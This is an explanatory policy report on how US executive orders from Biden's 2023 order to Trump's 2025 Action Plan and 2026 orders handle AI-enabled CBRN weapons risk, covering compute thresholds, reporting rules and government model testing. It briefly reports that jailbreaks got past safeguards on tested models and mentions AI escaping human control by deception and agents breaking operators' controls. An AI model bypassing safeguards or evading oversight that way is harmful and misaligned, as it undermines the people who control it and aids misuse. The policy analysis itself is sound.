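# US executive policy on AI and CBRN weapons risk, from Biden's 2023 order to Trump's Action Plan

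## What Biden's 2023 order said about AI and CBRN weapons

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons kill or injure by poison, disease, scattered radioactive material or nuclear explosion. Very few people can make one, because the materials are hard to get and the work takes skill. Someone who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen, for example, has to know which methods work and what to do when they fail. The worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a model able to answer expert questions could supply some of that skill to people who lack it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

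Chatbots and AI tools trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, both raise concerns. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes how some of the biological tools can help design new biological agents, including viruses. The dangers from chatbots and biological tools are both hard to measure. The biosecurity group SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability.

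Since 2023, two US administrations have tried to limit the CBRN weapons risks from AI mainly through presidential powers. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 and set out a different approach in an AI Action Plan that July.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It rests on powers that the Constitution or existing law already gives the president, so it cannot create a statute or provide new funding, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's order reflected these limits, directing the Energy Department to carry out its testing plan only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". Biden needed a statute to impose duties on private companies, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, though critics disputed that use.

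### Which models Biden meant

The central term in the order is "dual-use foundation model". Under section 3(k), in the text that the Federal Register printed as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its data and not from labels that people supply.
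- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Biden's order lists three examples of such tasks. The first covers models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other two are powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and escape from human control by deception.

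A model met the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" even if it was released with safeguards meant to block its unsafe capabilities, so a company could not avoid the definition by training its model to refuse dangerous requests. This seems right, because safeguards can fail or be removed. Section 4.6, which ordered a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, listed the removal of safeguards as one of the risks.

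### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against theft or sabotage;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which are all that a thief needs in order to run the model), and how they guarded them;
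- the results of red-teaming, meaning structured tests in which people try to make a system fail or produce harmful output, and what the company had done to meet safety goals.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until the guidance appeared, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on a short list of dangers. The list included biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

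The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, including individuals, to report its location and computing power.

These were all duties to report. No company needed a licence to train or release a model, and the order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop one. Strictly, a company that ran no red-team tests had no results to send. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the order did not oblige companies to run tests or secure their weights, though they think the reporting pushed companies hard in that direction, since nobody wants to look irresponsible to a regulator. (Their own introduction describes the order as requiring both, which shows how easy the slip is.)

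### The thresholds, with the arithmetic

Nobody can measure a model's weapons knowledge before the model exists. Biden therefore used a stand-in that a company can calculate in advance: training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
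- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a line a thousand times lower;
- any cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal networking, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A common estimate shows what these numbers mean:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word or, in a protein model, typically one amino acid. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token in training, with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

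A general model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the general threshold of 10^26. A protein model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would use 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^12, or about 1.01 × 10^23 operations, just over the biological threshold of 10^23.

The protein model shows a flaw in the order's drafting. It exceeds the threshold for biological models, but its 7 billion parameters are well short of the "tens of billions" in section 3(k)'s definition of a dual-use foundation model, and protein sequences are hardly "broad data". Section 4.2(b) applies the threshold to "any model", which suggests that Biden meant to cover such models. But the required reports concern dual-use foundation models, and a company's lawyers could have argued that the protein model was not one.

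*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, found one biological model above the order's reporting threshold. That model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion protein tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × 10^23 operations, which matches Epoch AI's own figure. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed the model and finished training it four months before Biden signed the order.

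Epoch AI also noticed a gap in the biological threshold, which covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, probably fell outside it because protein and gene databases were only part of its training data. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in its training data, and neither threshold would cover it because the data would still be mostly text.

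A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations and about 17 minutes to reach 10^23. Real training runs take longer because they never keep every chip fully busy. In practice, the government learned almost nothing about biological models from the cluster rule. BioMap and Tsinghua used 768 Nvidia A100 chips, each rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which gave their cluster about 1/400 of the speed that required reporting.

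### What agencies had to do

Section 4.4 deals with CBRN threats directly, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Together with related provisions it set these tasks:

| Section | Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense Department | Hire the National Academies to study how AI could raise or lower biological risk, and the risks of training models on government-held pathogen data | Contract by 27 February 2024 (120 days) |
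| 4.4(a)(i) | Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how AI could help people make CBRN weapons; report to the president on which types of model are risky and how to regulate or oversee them | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
| 4.4(b)(i) | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | NIST | Begin work with industry on technical standards for screening | 27 April 2024 (180 days) |
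| 4.4(b)(iii) | Agencies that fund life-science research | Make purchase from suppliers that follow the framework a condition of funding | 180 days after the framework |
| 4.4(b)(iv) | Department of Homeland Security | Develop a way to stress-test the screening | 180 days after the framework |
| 4.1(b) | Energy Department | Plan and build tools to test whether models can produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
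| 4.7(a) | Chief Data Officer Council | Write guidelines for security reviews of federal data that could help someone make CBRN weapons | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |

The DNA provisions take up more of section 4.4 than any other topic. This focus is sound because a model can only give advice, and a person who wants to build a pathogen from its genetic code still has to obtain the DNA. Screening works at that point regardless of which model, if any, gave the advice.

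Companies were to report their own test results, and the government needed the Energy Department's tools to check them. Biden asked for tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, so that they would not soon be out of date, and for guardrails to reduce the risks identified with them. The order asked only for recommendations on stricter rules for developers, from Homeland Security for models that may present CBRN risks and from the Secretary of Commerce, under section 4.6, for models whose weights anyone can download.

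### Is counting operations any use?

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls Biden's order the first real-world example of a compute threshold. The order started a debate about whether such thresholds make sense.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look. They think tests of the models themselves should then decide what precautions to require. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of those links is loose. Still, a developer can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without seeing company secrets, and a developer cannot cut it without making the model worse,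 at least with the same methods. A threshold also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using a chip rental rate that they admit is optimistic.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that even this relies too much on compute. No government has justified its choice of threshold. The European Union chose 10^25 operations for its AI Act, and Biden chose 10^26. Small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The difference in training compute is smaller, since developers now train small models on many more tokens, but Falcon still used more. Better data and later refinement both improve models without much extra training compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which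 abilities appear at which scale. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year with the models released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

These objections matter less because Biden's order only required developers to report models above the threshold. If it had banned those models, Hooker's evidence would be a nearly decisive argument against it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that when a registration rule catches a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good answer to the objection that the threshold catches too many models, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to report.

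That error has become more likely. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace has held since October 2023, a model that took 10^26 operations to train then would take about 6 × 10^24 today. Developers can also use more compute when running a model, so that it works longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, though older models may plateau and waste most of the extra compute. Including that compute in the count would be complicated, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

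### What has happened to the lines since

Biden set the general threshold above every model then known, and it stayed above them for most of the time the order was in force. Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model over 10^26 operations by July 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first released model estimated to exceed the threshold was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. The threshold still had some use before then, because companies had to report planned training as well as finished models, but its main effect would have come later.

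The order's training threshold of 10^26 operations would now cover many models. In the same 2025 projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, almost ten times the threshold. Clusters have grown as quickly. At 16-bit precision, the order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Colossus 1 data centre reached that size in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. To cover only the few largest developers, the government would have had to raise them by now, although concern about more efficient training would have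 been a reason to lower them.

Biological models have grown differently. Their scale increased rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then much more slowly, according to Villalobos and Atanasov in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 of them. Even Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold suits this field. Specialized biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so many more groups can build them, and their capabilities depend more on the quality of the data. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes a rule that would cover models trained with very large compute on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data.

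## How agencies carried out the order and what its revocation ended

Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months. Agencies finished several tasks that needed only a survey or a study, but they were still working on the permanent arrangements, such as a reporting rule and a system for classified tests, when Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

### Reports from AI companies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which studies defence suppliers, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the department's deadline. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so the public doesn't know what the companies reported.

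A survey only captures one moment, so BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The rule would require a company to email BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months (Federal Register, 2024). It would cover clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in Biden's order. BIS would then send questions on the topics in Biden's order, including red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

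The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the country. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

The proposal left out biological models. BIS planned to cover those above the order's lower biological threshold in a separate survey, but it does not appear to have published one. The omission was serious because the general threshold was far too high to cover these models.

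The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, two months before the revocation.

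### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST. The order did not mention AISI, so revoking the order would not abolish the institute.

AISI could not demand access to companies' models, so it relied on voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all the leading companies.

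The institute also worked on guidance for developers on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It published a draft in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025, but had not finished the guidance when the order was revoked days later.

Nuclear risk was harder for AISI to test alone, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. TRAINS had published no test results when Biden left office two months later.

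### What the 2024 biology tests found

AISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, both before release. Each institute ran its own tests, but the British one did not publish its biology results, so the findings below are all from AISI.

For the report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. LAB-Bench's developers had also given the questions to PhD-level biologists, whose scores served as a comparison. The institute used five of the eight categories, with 1,166 questions in all. The December report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) used the same five.

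| Skill tested | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker |
| Planning the steps to build recombinant DNA | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Understanding and fixing laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Reading figures in research papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
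| Reading tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

For the first two skills, AISI let the models write and run code with standard biology software, since the human experts had used software too. Claude beat the experts on sequences when it had these tools but scored well below them when it didn't. A government that tested only the model without tools would have underestimated what a user could do with it.

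o1's score also rose to match the experts' when AISI asked it each recombinant-DNA question 20 times and took its most common answer. But with only 33 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences in this category could be due to chance.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may rule out the wrong answers without knowing the right one. AISI tested for this by rewriting 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce their own answers. Scores generally fell, but some of the errors were small. For example, o1 gave the length of one DNA fragment as 380 when the correct answer was 379.

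The questions tested ordinary research skills and did not directly measure help with weapons. AISI published no tests of chemical, radiological or nuclear knowledge. It wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk, and suggested laboratory trials in which people attempt practical tasks with AI help. It was right to be cautious, because someone who can fix a protocol on paper may still be unable to make it work in a laboratory.

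The safeguard tests had clearer results. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked in most cases on the version the US institute tested. This supports Biden's decision to define dangerous models by what they could do, regardless of their safeguards. The scores are now only of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

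### What the studies concluded

The Department of Homeland Security gave Biden its report on AI and CBRN threats in late April 2024, around the deadline, and published it in June. According to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), the report focused on chemical and biological agents and drew on experts from the department's own staff, the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and outside testing groups. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the department's warning that wide access to advanced AI could give attackers an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

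Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security found problems in some chemical and biological models, including high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data. The department expected further development to improve their accuracy. Biden had asked how the government should regulate or oversee risky models. Dille reported for the news site MeriTalk that the department recommended, among other things, that third parties test models before release and that someone collect reports of hazards afterwards.

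In July 2024, the Commerce Department finished its report on AI models whose weights anyone can download. It recommended that the government monitor the risks of these models but not restrict them yet.

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, took longer. The Defense Department commissioned their study under the order, but they published it in March 2025, after the revocation. In National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert committee judged AI-enabled biological tools against three harmful uses:

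- **Designing molecules such as toxins.** Existing tools could already help with this, because they can predict and design protein structures.
- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** The tools could offer only limited help, because they could not accurately predict how a pathogen causes disease or spreads.
- **Designing a virus from scratch.** No available tool could do this, and there was not enough suitable data to train one.

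The tools were most useful for designing toxins, which are the weapons least able to cause a pandemic because they can kill the people exposed to them but cannot spread from person to person. Someone would still have to make whatever the software designed.

The committee's conclusion about new viruses soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The researchers used a well-studied natural virus as a template, and designing viruses that infect people is a different and harder problem. Even so, the committee's findings describe the tools of early 2025 and are a poor guide to what later tools can do.

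### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's order had also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, and he signed it on 24 October 2024. White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made AISI the government's main contact for voluntary tests of private companies' models. AISI would lead unclassified testing for biological and chemical risks, among others, while the Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk. The main CBRN tasks were:

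| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete the first of these tests, with modified versions of the model where appropriate | 22 April 2025 |
| AISI | Seek to test at least two leading models before release, including for help with biological or chemical weapons | 22 April 2025 |
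| AISI | Tell developers how to measure abilities relevant to those weapons | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security, AISI | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 22 May 2025 |
| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project able to run those classified tests | 21 July 2025 |

All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office. The list also suggests that the Energy Department's work was unfinished. Three months after its July 2024 deadline for building testing tools, Biden was still asking it to develop a rapid testing capability.

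The plan called for classified tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Such tests may require government scientists to do work that looks like weapons development, which an international treaty bans. Biden therefore asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for an offensive programme.

### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, as one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in Executive Order 14148 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). He also told his domestic and economic policy advisers to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders. He told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

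Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an AI Action Plan. It also ordered a second review, specifically of actions taken under Biden's AI order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy, where the law allowed.

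Revocation immediately ended the order's instructions to agencies, including those for the Commerce Department to collect reports on models and clusters and for NIST to write the guidance on red-teaming. The proposed reporting rule had cited Biden's order as part of its authority, so BIS could not have adopted it unchanged.

But BIS kept its power to survey industry, which comes from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that was not on Trump's list of revoked orders. A later administration could therefore send AI companies another survey without a new law.

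AISI survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up within an existing agency, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order either. The National Academies study continued under its contract. The White House's 2024 framework for screening DNA orders also remained in place at first.

Trump's orders did not specify what should happen to other work, including TRAINS and AISI's draft guidance. The White House does not appear to have published a full list of what its reviewers kept or dropped.

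NSM-25 was a separate memorandum, so it stayed formally in force after the order was revoked. Trump put it under review, and its testing deadlines passed during his presidency. He rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Its public text requires testing of the AI systems that those agencies use, but sets no tests of whether models could help someone make CBRN weapons. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by early September 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether such tests continue under it.

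### Was Trump right to revoke it?

Trump argued mainly that Biden's order held back innovation. In Executive Order 14179, he described the policies he was revoking as barriers to American AI innovation. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

That is hard to reconcile with the reporting rule. A company able to pay for a training run of 10^26 operations could surely handle a few hundred hours of paperwork a year, and no company needed permission to train or release a model. The burden would have grown as more models crossed the threshold, although Biden had told the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date. Companies also had reason to worry about the security of the information they handed over, which BIS called "extremely sensitive".

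The legal objection is more serious. Critics argued that Congress passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise a commercial technology. BIS responded in its proposed rule by citing the president's power under the Act to collect information for studies of whether US industry can support national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security. BIS argued that makers of military equipment already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It said the government also needed to prepare defence suppliers for enemies or terrorists who use the models to develop weapons.

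The argument works well for a single survey of who is building what, which resembles the studies that BIS carries out in other industries. It is less convincing for quarterly reports with no end date, or for test results on whether a chatbot could help a terrorist grow a pathogen, because those look more like safety regulation than a study of industrial capacity. Still, the Act's wording is broad and gives the president a lot of discretion, and no court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump's revocation of the order made it moot. A new statute would have been a sounder basis, but Congress had not passed one.

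Neither argument required Trump to revoke all of Biden's order. Much of the opposition concerned its provisions on discrimination, privacy, workers and immigration. The order relied on the Defense Production Act for the company reports, not for the government's own studies and tests. Trump could have kept the CBRN provisions that applied only to agencies, but he revoked the whole order, and neither of his January orders mentions CBRN weapons.

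## Trump's Action Plan and the institute that tests models

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and kept its main tasks. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would write voluntary guidance, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had given AISI much the same role.

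Lutnick also gave the institute some new work:

- testing the AI systems of foreign adversaries, including for backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider take control);
- assessing how widely people use foreign AI and who is ahead in the international competition;
- representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The last of these is in tension with testing, because an institute that argues the industry's case abroad has less reason to publicise flaws in the industry's products.

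CAISI's tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, but this is probably not significant, because the list gives only examples and Biden had already put the Energy Department in charge of testing AI models for nuclear risks.

### Retreat or narrowing?

The new name drops the word "safety", which can look like a retreat from it. Lutnick also complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", an odd charge because AISI had no power to regulate anyone. A focus on "demonstrable" risks could also exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as a model that escapes human control by deception, one of the three examples in Biden's order.

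The alternative reading is that Lutnick narrowed the institute's work to national security. For CBRN weapons this fits the text better, because he listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among the institute's priorities. How much the institute can do depends largely on the word "demonstrable", which the department did not define. CAISI could do everything AISI did if a laboratory test is enough to demonstrate a risk, but it would be no use in preventing a pandemic if somebody has to be harmed first.

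Its later work suggests the broader meaning. In October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls without anyone instructing them to, which is the loss of control that Biden's order addressed.

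### What the Action Plan says about testing

Trump published his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, as Executive Order 14179 had required. Most of it is about speeding up innovation, building data centres and exporting American AI. The passage on testing models for weapons risks comes near the end.

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons". CAISI is to lead tests of these systems, together with agencies with expertise in these weapons. The Plan also recommends that the government recruit leading AI researchers and keep its tests up to date.

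The Action Plan gives CAISI no new powers. The tests are to take place "in partnership with frontier AI developers", so a company can refuse. The plan sets no deadlines or minimum number of models to test, and gives no instructions for what to do if a test finds that a model is dangerous.

The Plan's reason for testing also differs from Biden's. His order was mainly concerned with models that help non-experts make weapons. The testing passage in the Plan argues that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This is a good argument for testing even a model with excellent safeguards, since a foreign equivalent may have none. (Malicious individuals do appear in the Plan, in its separate passage on biosecurity.)

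| | Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Trump's Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from companies | Required on training, security and test results | None |
| Compute thresholds | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | None |
| CBRN testing | Energy Department builds tools; companies report their own results | CAISI leads tests with willing developers |
| Models whose weights anyone can download | Consultation on the risks and benefits | Active encouragement |
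| Biological data | Security reviews of federal data that could help someone make weapons | More data for science and AI, with an exception for sensitive data |
| Legal force | Bound agencies, and companies through the Defense Production Act | Recommendations to agencies |

The Plan says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is a fair word, and it suggests that the order was not itself such a regime.

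The Plan is a list of "recommended policy actions" and does not bind companies. Binding them would take a further order, a rule or a funding condition. But agencies answer to the president, so they can quickly carry out recommendations that fall within their existing powers. CAISI published its first evaluation under the Plan ten weeks after the Plan's release.

Biden never restricted open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, so the Plan changes the tone of policy on them more than the law. It leaves release "fundamentally up to the developer" and points out that these models help start-ups, academic researchers and organisations that can't send sensitive data to an outside company. These benefits are real, but the passage does not mention weapons, or that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

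The two policies differ more sharply on data. Biden ordered security reviews, while Trump's Plan proposes sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land, partly to train future biological models. It would also require federally funded researchers to disclose "non-proprietary, non-sensitive" datasets that AI models use in their research. Most such data is harmless. The only safeguard against disclosing dangerous data is the word "non-sensitive", and the passage doesn't specify who decides what counts as sensitive.

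### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Action Plan asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI has published several reports on them. Only one of the reports below tested for anything close to help with CBRN weapons.

| Date | Model | Subjects tested | CBRN misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Performance, cost, security, censorship | None in the published summary |
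| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking, software, science, mathematics | None reported |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Performance, hacking, security, safeguards | Willingness to answer sensitive biology questions |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking | None |

The first report compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This result matters for any kind of misuse.

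The science tests in the later reports measure general scientific knowledge rather than the ability to help make weapons. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro olympiad problems and graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A high score indicates knowledge that might be useful to a weapon-maker, but also to almost everyone else. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered a similar range. CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

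The exception is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026. When CAISI gave it a private set of sensitive biology questions, it complied more often and gave more relevant detail than the American models, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show whether they would have helped anyone. The test also measured only what users could get by prompting, though CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. For such a model, the knowledge of dangerous biology it contains matters more than how often it refuses, and CAISI published nothing about that knowledge.

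There may be a good reason for the silence, since a public ranking of models by their usefulness for weapons would also show terrorists which one to download. NIST (2026) lists assessments of "dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical, and biological domains" as part of CAISI's work in slides from March 2026. The institute therefore probably does more CBRN testing than its public reports suggest, but outsiders can't judge how good that testing is.

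### The 2026 order on advanced AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a "covered frontier model" category and required agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining such models before release. Some press reports link the order to bioweapons, but the Congressional Research Service describes it as primarily about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

As the Congressional Research Service notes, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model counts as "covered" only because of its "advanced cyber capabilities", which agencies assess with a classified set of tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Biden's definition had also included CBRN weapons and escape from human control.

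The order describes a framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- help choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The administration finalised the framework that August. Companies can still decline to take part, because the order expressly bars using this section to require a licence or permit for new models.

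A specialised biological model that is useless at hacking would fall outside the order, however great its biological risk. But the largest general models tend to be good at both hacking and biology, so the government may still see most of the models that worry biosecurity experts. The order does not stop CAISI from testing those models for biological risks under its own agreements, but it does not call for such tests or mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and they only have to consult NIST.

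The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government has therefore gone beyond voluntary measures, at least over hacking.

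### A small institute under a third name

By mid-October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean the institute studies only systems far beyond human ability.

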